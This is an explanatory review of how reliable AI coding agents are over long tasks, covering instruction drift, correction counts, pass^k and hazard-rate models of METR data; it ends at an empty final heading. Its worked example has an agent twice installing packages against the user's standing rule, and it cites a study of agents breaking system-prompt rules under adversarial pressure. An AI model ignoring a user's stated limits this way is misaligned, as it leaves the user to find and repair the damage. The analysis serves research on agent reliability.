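# How reliable AI agents are over long tasks: instruction drift, user corrections and their cost

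## Sessions, drift, corrections and reliability: the basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools. It edits files, runs commands or searches the web, reads the result, and repeats this until it produces a final answer. The most widely used agents write software. People use Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, for jobs that would take a skilled programmer hours.

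Users commonly complain that on jobs of that length, agents depart from instructions they followed earlier and need the user to step in, sometimes several times, before the result is right. Researchers have studied both problems with mathematical models, controlled tests and records of real work, but their findings are hard to compare, partly because they use the same words for different things. "Drift" has at least four meanings in this literature, and "long" has three.

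### An example session

Suppose a developer maintains a small theatre's booking website. She opens a session, which is one continuous exchange between a user and an agent, and asks for a button that exports bookings as a spreadsheet. She also tells the agent that, for the whole session, it must not install new packages (ready-made code from other people, which someone then has to keep up to date).

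Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what happens next inside Codex, and other agents work similarly. The software sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's message. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as opening a file. If it requests a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. Each tool call is a step. A turn runs from the user's message to the agent's final message and, according to Bolin, may include hundreds of tool calls. In the developer's first turn, which takes 14 steps, the agent writes the export using the project's existing code, runs the tests and reports that it has finished.

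The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and memory and runs the loop. Anthropic calls it the harness. For example, Claude Code is the harness for the model Claude. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published by Anthropic, points out that any test of an agent tests the model and the scaffold together. A fault in a session can therefore come from either.

In turn two the developer asks for a date filter. The agent works for nine steps and stops because the tests need a database password. She types the password in turn three, and four steps later the filter works. In turn four she asks for a PDF version of the export. This takes 38 steps, and at the thirtieth the agent installs a PDF package. She objects in turn five and repeats the rule. The agent removes the package and writes the PDF code itself over 17 steps, but it also installs a font package. She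 deletes that package by hand and switches to a built-in font. In turn six she tells the agent that it broke the rule again, that she has repaired the damage, and that it should only write a summary of the changes. The agent writes the summary in three steps.

The prompt grows during a session because each new turn includes the earlier messages and tool results. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a session nears this limit, the scaffold replaces older parts of it with a summary, a process called compaction. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in compaction, and advises users to put lasting rules in a project file, which the scaffold rereads from disk afterwards.

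Several current Claude models have a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic, and 85 steps would seldom fill it. But users can make compaction start earlier. Suppose it happened halfway through turn four and the summary left out the package rule. The agent would then have installed the PDF package without the rule in its context. That would not explain the font package, because the developer had restated the rule at the start of the turn in which the agent installed it. Her two complaints about the rule may therefore have different causes.

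### Five faults that look alike

A user who says "it didn't do what I told it" may be describing any of five faults.

| Fault | How it could appear in the booking session | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction drift | The agent keeps the package rule at first and breaks it more often as the session goes on | Compliance early and failure later, under the same instruction |
| Breaking a rule from the first step | The agent installs a package in turn one | Failure as common at the start as at the end |
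| Misreading a vague request | The developer asks for a "simpler" page and the agent removes columns she needs | No stated rule forbids the action, and a more exact request would have prevented it |
| Following the old version of a changed instruction | She switches from American to European dates in turn three, and turn five still produces American ones | The output fits an instruction that she has replaced |
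| Ordinary technical error | The PDF comes out with blank pages | The agent attempts the right thing within the rules, and the code fails |

Instruction drift is an agent's growing departure from an instruction that the user or the scaffold gave earlier and that still applies. The term applies whatever the cause, whether the instruction was lost in compaction or is still in the context but has no effect.

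Other authors use "drift" more loosely, or for something else. *Wink* (2026), which describes a system for getting coding agents back on track, applies "specification drift" to any deviation from the user's request, including one in the first step. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures "persona drift", a change in how a coding assistant presents itself. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, study "intent drift", in which requests the user has replaced or withdrawn still affect the answer. This is the changed instruction in the table above.

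Zhang and colleagues gave models tasks in a single message and then gave them the same tasks through long dialogues full of revisions. The mean score fell from 0.778 to 0.469. In a control with the same number of turns as the revised dialogues, they stated the whole task in the first turn and followed it with neutral confirmations, and the score was 0.734. Most of the loss therefore came with the revisions, so it would be a mistake to read "intent drift" as forgetting over time. The control also tests whether an early instruction lasts. The score declined only slightly, but the test was easy because the intervening turns contained no work.

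The developer's session alone cannot show whether her agent drifted. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of breaking the package rule in every turn, however old the rule is. It breaks the rule in turn one in 20% of sessions and gets through six turns without a breach in 0.8⁶, or 26%. In the other 54%, it complies at first and fails later, which looks just like drift even though the agent is no worse in turn six than in turn one. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far, and for this agent it is constant. To show drift, one needs breach rates at early and late points over many sessions.

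The early and late requests must also be equally hard. A spreadsheet export needs no package, but a PDF export is laborious without one, so the agent may have obeyed in turn one only because it was easy to. A fair comparison would put the PDF request first in some sessions and fourth in others, under the same rule, many times each. *ContextEcho* uses a similar design for its own subject. It copies long recorded coding sessions at several positions, some before compaction and some after, and applies the same 25 probes to each copy.

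Real agents can have more than one of these faults at once. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an agent that led people through reflective conversations and was told to ask one question at a time. In both of the studies it covers, the agent asked several questions in about 40% of its turns, and it also drifted more as sessions went on. A session-wide average like this mixes a constant habit with a late decline, and only a breakdown by position in the session would separate them. Pressure on the agent makes the causes even harder to separate. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents increasingly broke rules in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a scaffold sends with every request. Adversarial pressure to break the rules made this significantly worse. The number of steps did too, but much less consistently.

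Records of ordinary work are weaker evidence on this point. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled the causes of breakdowns in 20,574 real sessions. They attributed only 4.3% of the breakdowns to lost context and 36% to a broad class in which the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received. That class includes both rules broken immediately and rules broken after long compliance, so the true share of drift could be well above 4.3%.

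### Counting corrections

As Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes, an agent ordinarily ends its turn when it judges the task complete or needs more information, and the user then checks the work and writes the next message. The user therefore usually has to notice any fault. Researchers and companies count what happens next in three ways, each of which gives a different number for the booking session.

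Pushback is a user message that corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that it failed. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses these categories for recorded coding sessions and reports pushback in 45.7% of turns. It separately counts interruptions, in which the user stops the agent mid-turn. The booking session has two pushback messages, in turns five and six. Its pushback rate is 33% if all six user messages are counted, or 40% if the opening message is excluded because there is nothing yet to push back against.

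In a correction cycle, the user notices a fault and tells the agent, and the agent tries again. The session has one correction cycle, for the PDF package. The font package doesn't add another because the developer gave up on the agent and did the repair herself. Of the three counts, this one is the closest to a measure of cost, since every cycle takes another attempt by the agent and another check by the user.

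An intervention is any human input that a running task needs to succeed, whether or not it corrects a fault. The developer's session has three: the password, the objection to the PDF package, and the repair by hand. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the share of successful tasks that had at least one intervention. On that measure, her session counts the same as one in which she only typed a password.

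None of the three counts measures the number of faults. If the developer had deleted the font package without commenting, the agent would have made the same mistake, but the pushback count would have dropped to one. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they recognise a breakdown only when the developer's pushback makes it visible in the log. They expect to miss small coding errors more often than broken rules, because people often just fix small errors themselves.

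### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether an agent can do a task, and reliability is whether it does so every time. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) links capability to success on a single attempt and reliability to consistent success over repeated attempts. Researchers usually measure capability by pass@1, the probability that one attempt succeeds. Many measure reliability by pass^k, the probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed.

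If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the probability of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is nearly 100% for eight attempts by this agent. It suits work where someone can pick out a good result from several attempts, but not a customer's refund request, where the agent gets only one attempt.

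Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k and defined it as an average over tasks. They run each task n times, count the c runs that succeed, and estimate

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. Because of the averaging, one cannot work out pass^k from an overall success rate. If an agent never fails on half of its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, its pass@1 is 90% and its pass^8 is 58%, where the simple power gives 43%.

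The benchmark's results show the same thing on a larger scale. It tests customer-service agents against a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only 0.61⁸, or 2%, on all eight. The model must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and done poorly on others.

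*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability more broadly, drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering. It divides reliability into consistency across runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limits on how bad a failure can be. It treats all four as independent of capability. For example, its formula for consistent outcomes gives a task with success rate p a score of (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds 90% of the time gets 0.64, one that succeeds half the time gets 0, and one that always fails gets 1, the highest score. Pass^k would give the agent that always fails 0, so which of two agents counts as more reliable can depend on the measure.

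Whether a session counts as a success can also depend on how much human help the measure allows. The theatre's export button, filter and PDF all work in the end, so the session succeeds by the standard OpenAI applies to its researchers' tasks, which permits interventions. It fails as an unaided attempt, which is what most pass@1 scores measure.

### Three meanings of a "long" task

The length of a task can mean the time a person would need for it, the number of steps the agent takes, or the number of turns the user takes. The booking session might take a person three hours, and it has 85 steps and six turns. The time horizon, a widely quoted measure of progress, uses human working time. It is the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%.

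Tasks that take people the same amount of time can require very different numbers of steps from an agent. Khanal and colleagues found that document-processing tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take people equally long need 15 to 25. If errors build up with every step, the number of steps is the more relevant measure of length, and the software tasks are longer. The number of turns is a separate measure. A user can hand over a day's work in one message and never write another, and that session would offer no chance to observe pushback, however many steps it took.

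Even the word "turn" is used in more than one sense. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code defines it as above, but the company's testing guide describes agents that call tools "over many turns", where the meaning is closer to steps.

The time an agent spends running can also be confused with the time a person would need for the same task. OpenAI reported that over half of successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved an intervention, but those hours were estimates of how long a person would take. Fortune (2026) described them as tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours". An agent may take far less time than that, or more.

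## Mathematical models of how failures and corrections add up

The simplest model of a long task is a chain of steps that all have to go right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. At 99% per step, this drops below one half at step 69, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. At the same rate, the 85 steps of the theatre developer's session would all go right only 43% of the time. An agent would need a success rate of 99.93% per step to have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps.

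Even an agent with a constant hazard rate will rarely finish a long enough task, so a low success rate on long tasks is not by itself evidence that agents get worse as they work.

The steps of a real task are neither equally risky nor independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), which models the text a language model writes rather than an agent's actions, assumes that most of the risk comes from a few key words, whose number grows more slowly than the text. Suppose the same holds for agents, the number of risky steps is the square root of the total, and each risky step has a 95% chance of success. A 100-step task then has 10 risky steps and succeeds 60% of the time. A 400-step task has 20 and succeeds 36% of the time, compared with 13% if risk were spread evenly over the steps. The square-root growth is a hypothesis, but the example shows how much the forecast depends on whether risk is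 spread evenly.

Khanal and colleagues reject independence for a different reason. In their tests, success fell faster with task length than independent steps would predict. They infer that errors at different steps are positively correlated, and argue that this makes long tasks exponentially worse. But if the average error rate per step stays the same, positive correlation concentrates the errors in fewer runs, so more runs have none. In the extreme case, where a run errs either at every step or at none, a 1% error rate leaves 99% of runs error-free at any length. The faster decline must have another cause, such as an error rate that rises during the run.

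### Adding repair

Agents also fix some of their own errors, for example when a test fails and they try again. Suppose a step goes wrong with probability e, and the agent catches and fixes a share r of its errors before they do lasting damage. The probability of success becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

With an error rate of e = 1% per step and a correction rate of r = 90%, one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error. The chance of success then falls to 50% at about step 693 instead of step 69, and the 85-step session would succeed 92% of the time instead of 43%. In this formula, catching 90% of errors has the same effect as making 90% fewer.

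The formula overstates the benefit of repair, because it treats a fixed error as if it had never happened. Wang and colleagues use a slightly more detailed model with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% have not failed.

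Tran-Truong and Le generalise this approach in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026). They sort the steps in an agent's logs into states, count how often runs move from one state to another, and calculate how many times, on average, a run visits each state before it succeeds or fails. For the three-state example, this calculation gives an average of 53 steps before failure without recovery and 220 with it. Their fitted models predicted the success rates of held-back runs to within about five percentage points, but only on controlled test data. They leave raw logs from the main agent benchmarks to future work.

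The value of r for real agents is much less clear. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. This suggests that the agents missed many chances for repair. However, these data cannot give a value for r, because a sample of failures leaves out every run that a repair saved.

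The value of r may also change during a run. Wang and colleagues cite results from SWE-agent, an early coding agent, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. One failure may make the next more likely, or the edits that fail once may just be the hard ones. The same ambiguity affects the larger debate about whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

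### Ord's half-life

Most of that debate uses data from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents on tasks of known length and measures length by the time a person needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. Success on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

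where h is the agent's half-life, the same thing as its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work, which explains why it cannot simply do a one-day task twice.

Under this model, the 50% horizon determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon must be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to 0.32, given the noise. The 99% horizon would be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would divide the horizon by about ten.

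Ord thought the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

People did not fit the constant-hazard pattern. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so with a constant hazard they would have completed about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the graph may mix people of different ability. He added in a footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could distort the curves for agents in the same way.

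### Curves with a changing hazard

METR fits a log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Hamilton (2026) instead fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale, and k determines how the hazard changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer a run has survived, the less likely it is to fail in the next moment.

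Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. This changed Ord's mind, and he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate.

The table shows what each curve implies in practice for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The values of k and β are close to published estimates.

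| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 20% |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves give matching success rates for four-hour tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12. Ord puts the gap at a factor of 20 for the curves actually fitted to METR's data.

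The data do not show whether the Weibull or the log-logistic curve is right. Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven models. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), both predicted results on held-out groups of tasks about equally well. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. These curves therefore cannot provide a safe task length for anyone who needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100.

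### Why a curve across tasks cannot show the hazard within one

Both of Ord's positions, the constant hazard and the falling one, read METR's curve as if it followed a single task from start to finish. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that measuring the curve more precisely cannot make this reading valid, because METR observes each task at only one length. The points at 15 minutes and two hours come from different tasks, and nobody has measured how agents are doing 15 minutes into the two-hour tasks.

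An example shows what can go wrong. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent's half-life is four hours on easy tasks and 15 minutes on hard ones, and the hazard is constant within each task. The agent would then complete 73% of 15-minute tasks, 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks.

The hazard doesn't fall in any individual task, but it appears to fall steeply if those figures are treated as a single survival curve. On that curve, the agent loses 27% of its runs in the first 15 minutes, 7% of the remaining runs in the 15 minutes after the first hour, and less than 5% of those remaining in the 15 minutes after the second hour. The apparent fall occurs because hard tasks drop out of the successes, so almost all the successes left at two hours are on easy tasks.

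Demographers have known this effect since the 1970s. Zhao works out how far it reaches for agents by giving each task its own difficulty Z, so that an agent's chance of completing it is

exp(−Z(t/s)^k).

Here k describes the hazard within a task, while Z can vary between tasks in any way, provided its distribution is the same for long and short tasks. Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 can come from any within-task k of 0.6 or more. For a log-logistic curve, the lower limit on k is β. Hamilton's estimates therefore rule out only a very steeply falling hazard, and the true k could be 0.6, 1 or 2. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard (k = 1) but differed in difficulty, the Weibull fit to the overall curve gave a shape of 0.53.

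METR's tasks vary greatly in how hard they are for an AI, even at the same length. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times longer. Some of that spread must be error in the human times, since METR estimates that one person's time on a task can easily be off by a factor of two or three. In Moss's model, the spread reduces Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon from 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty to less than one minute for tasks picked at random.

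### What repeated runs add

Running the same agent on the same task several times shows whether tasks differ widely in difficulty. When some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible, as in the τ-bench results, runs of the same task mostly agree. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs. They would have expected about 60% with independent runs and equal difficulty.

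Zhao turns this agreement into an estimate of k. If the runs are independent, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed is the square of the chance for one, and squaring doubles the exponent:

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) · t/s)^k).

The right-hand side is the chance of succeeding in a single attempt at a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every value of Z, so it also holds for the average over all tasks. One can therefore take the pass^2 rate at some length, find the longer length at which pass@1 is the same, and calculate k from the ratio of the two lengths.

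In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 45% of half-hour tasks, which equals its single-run success rate on one-hour tasks. The ratio of the two task lengths is 2, so k is 1, and the method recovers the constant hazard that the curve had obscured. If the hazard rises within tasks, a smaller increase in length lowers the success rate as much as requiring a second successful run, so the ratio is below 2. If the hazard falls, the ratio is above 2.

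Zhao applied this to the two public releases of METR's data, which cover 170 and 228 tasks and overlap heavily. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval lay entirely within the range for a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older release, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, every interval from runs launched at different times lay within the range for a rising hazard. The estimates of k for these five models run from about 2.3 to 4.1, which means that two successes in a row on a task were about as likely as one success on a task 1.2 to 1.35 times as long.

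The newer release gives a weaker result. With all pairs of runs, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals on the rising side. Only five of the ten had enough runs from different times for the stricter comparison, and three of those passed it. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed completing, and dropped those whose length METR had estimated, none of the ten did.

These findings rest on several assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm:

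- Repeated runs must be independent. If runs launched together share a faulty server, say, they will agree for reasons unrelated to the task, and the hazard will seem to rise. This is why Zhao compares runs from different times, though that does not help if the shared cause persists.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. A test suite whose long tasks are of a different kind from its short ones could push the estimate either way.
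- The number of repeats must not depend on difficulty in a way that changes with length, as it would if METR reran hard long tasks more often.
- The curve across tasks must be log-logistic, or near enough.

Using k to describe how an agent's hazard changes during a run also requires assuming that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a two-hour task. Without that assumption, a k above 1 means only that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people. This may well be the better reading. A k of 4 would mean that the hazard grows with the cube of the time elapsed, which is hard to explain as a gradual build-up of slips. And if an agent always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, the method would give an infinite k, even though nothing would be getting worse during any run.

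Little evidence therefore remains for a falling hazard, and the evidence for a rising one is tentative and comes from models that newer ones have since surpassed. A direct answer requires testing the same kind of task at several lengths. Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports one such test, in which older models' accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last.

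### Correction cycles: an illustration

The models so far end when the agent stops. In a session, the user then looks at the result and may send it back. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how such corrections could add up.

Suppose the work contains one fault. In each correction cycle the user reports one fault, and the agent fixes it with probability q. In the process the agent also creates b new faults on average. Let T be the expected number of cycles needed to clear one fault and everything that follows from it. The first cycle always takes place. After it, the old fault remains with probability 1 − q, there are b new ones on average, and each of these needs T further cycles:

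T = 1 + (1 − q)T + bT, which gives T = 1/(q − b).

The user can expect about 1.7 cycles if q = 0.8 and b = 0.2, but 5 if q = 0.6 and b = 0.4, even though the second agent still fixes most of what she reports. An agent with q = 0.6 that never broke anything would also need about 1.7 cycles, because the expected number depends only on the difference between q and b. The number climbs quickly as b approaches q, reaching 10 when q = 0.6 and b = 0.5. Once b reaches q, each cycle adds at least as many faults as it removes, on average, and the expected number of cycles is infinite.

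The single correction cycle in the theatre session went like that, with the agent replacing one forbidden package with another.

Real sessions can be shorter or longer than the model predicts. A user can report several faults in one message, which reduces the number of cycles. She can also miss a new fault, which shortens the session but leaves the fault in the product. The values of q and b can also change during a session, because the faults that remain after three attempts are probably the ones the agent is worst at fixing.

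Users can also stop correcting the agent and make the repair themselves, as the developer did. If each cycle takes her four minutes of explaining and checking, the second agent's five cycles take 20 minutes, so a clean repair by hand is better if it takes less time than that. With the first agent, the limit is just under seven minutes.

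## Experiments that lengthen the same task

It is hard to tell from recorded runs whether length itself makes agents fail, because difficult tasks also tend to take more steps. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered 200 questions three times each using a program that simulates water chemistry. It was right in 52% of runs of 5 to 11 steps, 35% of runs of 12 to 19 steps, and only one of the 11 longer runs. But the agent took more steps in the long runs because it was already having difficulty, and those runs consisted largely of failed simulations and repeated look-ups.

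Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the length themselves. They add more of the same kind of work and measure how accuracy changes. Even then, three things change at once. The agent has more chances to fail, its context contains more of its own mistakes, and the context is longer, with or without mistakes. If only the number of chances mattered, accuracy per step would stay constant and success would fall as in the simple chain of independent steps.

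### A running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that supplies all the knowledge and the plan, so the model only has to execute it. The prompt lists 100 common words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If the total is 40 and the next word is worth −12, the right reply is 28. A "step" here is one look-up and one addition, which is much less work than a typical tool call.

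The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models lasted longer, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have done so 86% of the time.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately by checking whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't count against later turns. Accuracy still fell in later turns, so more chances to fail cannot be the whole explanation. The hazard rose on this task, whereas Ord inferred a falling hazard by comparing different tasks.

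Keeping track of a changing state seems to be the difficult part of the task. Models stayed almost perfect over long sequences when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They slowly got worse when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and did worse still when they also had to look the numbers up.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern within single replies. One of their tasks was to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, so that no letter's answer depended on any other. The others were long additions and the multiplication of strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. They tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models without tools, and fitted the chance of a fully correct answer of length N with

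S(N) = exp(−β₀ · N · α^(N−1)).

Here β₀ is a basic error rate and α determines how much it grows with length. If α is 1, errors are independent and the rate is constant. If α is 1.01, the error rate per position is 2.7 times as high in a string of 100 as in a string of one. A constant error rate fitted the data badly for all 19 combinations of model and task. The chance of a correct answer fell to one half at lengths between 7 and 344. Three other curves with a rising error rate fitted about as well, so the fit is little evidence for this exact formula.

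These scores are for whole answers, so they don't show whether mistakes cluster towards the end or a longer string makes every position harder. The cause of the errors is also uncertain. Hou and colleagues describe the errors as influencing one another across the whole answer, but they mean this as a description of the data, not of what happens inside the model. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, add up until they cross a threshold. Their formula matched most of their results for Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1.

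*LongProc* (2025) had already found that the error rate per entry generally rose as outputs got longer, though Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate stayed constant on two tasks.

### Mistakes in the history

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues wrote the conversation history themselves. They filled the earlier turns with totals in the model's usual format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and tested the model at turn 100. The position in the task and the amount of text were about the same in every version, so the researchers could attribute differences in accuracy to the planted mistakes.

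The more mistakes the researchers planted in a model's earlier answers, the worse it did at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from the way language models learn. A model trains by predicting how a text is likely to continue, and a list of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer. Larger models were affected too. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of planted mistakes rose.

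Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations. It may also be because the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they work through each turn afresh. Their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not have the same effect, even when the history contained worked reasoning.

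Models that reason can still be misled by a mistake in their reasoning. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on tracking a series of swaps. With four or more swaps, the models scored near chance unless they wrote out the steps. When the experimenters altered a written step, no model recovered the right answer more than 6% of the time. This may not be self-conditioning, because a wrong intermediate result makes the final answer wrong even if the model carries out every later step correctly.

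A coding agent can suffer from both problems. It can't ignore its past answers as the Qwen3 models did, because its mistakes are in the files it has to build on. Reasoning may therefore protect it less than it protected those models in the running-total test.

Some evidence of self-conditioning comes from more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues looked through failed runs, already annotated by other researchers, for cases where agents repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress because of them. They judged that this happened in roughly 20% of failures in GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% in ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks described in text. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. An agent may also make several mistakes in a row because the task is too hard for it, which would look much the same.

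### The amount of text

The running-total experiment also shows that a longer history can lower accuracy even when it contains no errors. After a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn one, while the largest models hardly declined. But 100 of these turns probably amount to only a few thousand tokens, and a coding session can run to hundreds of thousands.

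Mittal tested the effect of text differently, with nine models from 2024 and 2025. The models had to update account balances, follow a variable through a series of changes, and make successive edits to a short string. In one version, the model received one instruction per turn and saw the full history. In another, it received the same instructions but saw a shortened history. In a third, it received all the instructions in one message.

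Success fell faster as steps were added with the shortened history than with the full one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if too much text were the problem. Mittal's estimates imply that doubling the number of steps would lower an 80% success rate to about 72% with the full history and 67% with the shortened one. With a single message, success started lower but fell about as fast as with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and the length of the context does not.

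That conclusion is too strong, because whether a shorter history helps seems to depend on what it leaves out. The shortened history also left out the agent's own earlier work, which it may have needed for later steps. When Sinha and colleagues let Gemma 3 12B see only the most recent turns, it became more accurate, and shorter windows helped more. In their task, the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past, so deleting old turns removes mistakes without removing needed information.

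There is also evidence that a task can have more steps without a higher error rate per step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that uses a separate agent for every move of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Each agent works from the current position and a fixed strategy. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the experimenters added disks, even though each extra disk doubles the number of moves. The error rates in the other experiments therefore probably rose because of material that built up in the context or because of the length of a single output.

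Splitting the work within a task can have a similar benefit. When Hou and colleagues divided the symbol strings into two parts and prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro separately for each, the length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 to 136, and with three parts it rose to 155. This fits either explanation, since each prompt involves less text and fewer of the model's own mistakes. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less when it also had to track an overall sign for the string, because it often made mistakes joining the parts.

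None of these results can be explained by the model filling its context window. Hou and colleagues saw accuracy collapse after at most a few hundred positions, in models that accept 100,000 tokens or more. Letting an agent keep more notes doesn't necessarily help either. *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (2026) found that the notes still diverged from the true state of the task. However, the only model tested was Gemma 2B, which is very small, and in one of the two tasks a resource could become unavailable without the agent being able to see it, which more memory could not fix.

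A more direct test adds irrelevant text without changing the task. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 open models a chain of four if–then rules and mixed in up to 128 irrelevant rules. Only some models got worse, and only with many added rules. In a separate test without irrelevant rules, most models also stayed near the maximum score on chains of up to 128 steps.

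Those scores may overstate the models' ability, because the right answer in both tests was always "True". In a third test, the rules contradicted each other and the expected answer was "Indeterminate". The models without special training in reasoning scored almost zero on this test, so some of their earlier success may have come from a tendency to answer "True". Also, 128 short rules, like 100 running totals, are very little text compared with a coding session.

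### Checking and recovery

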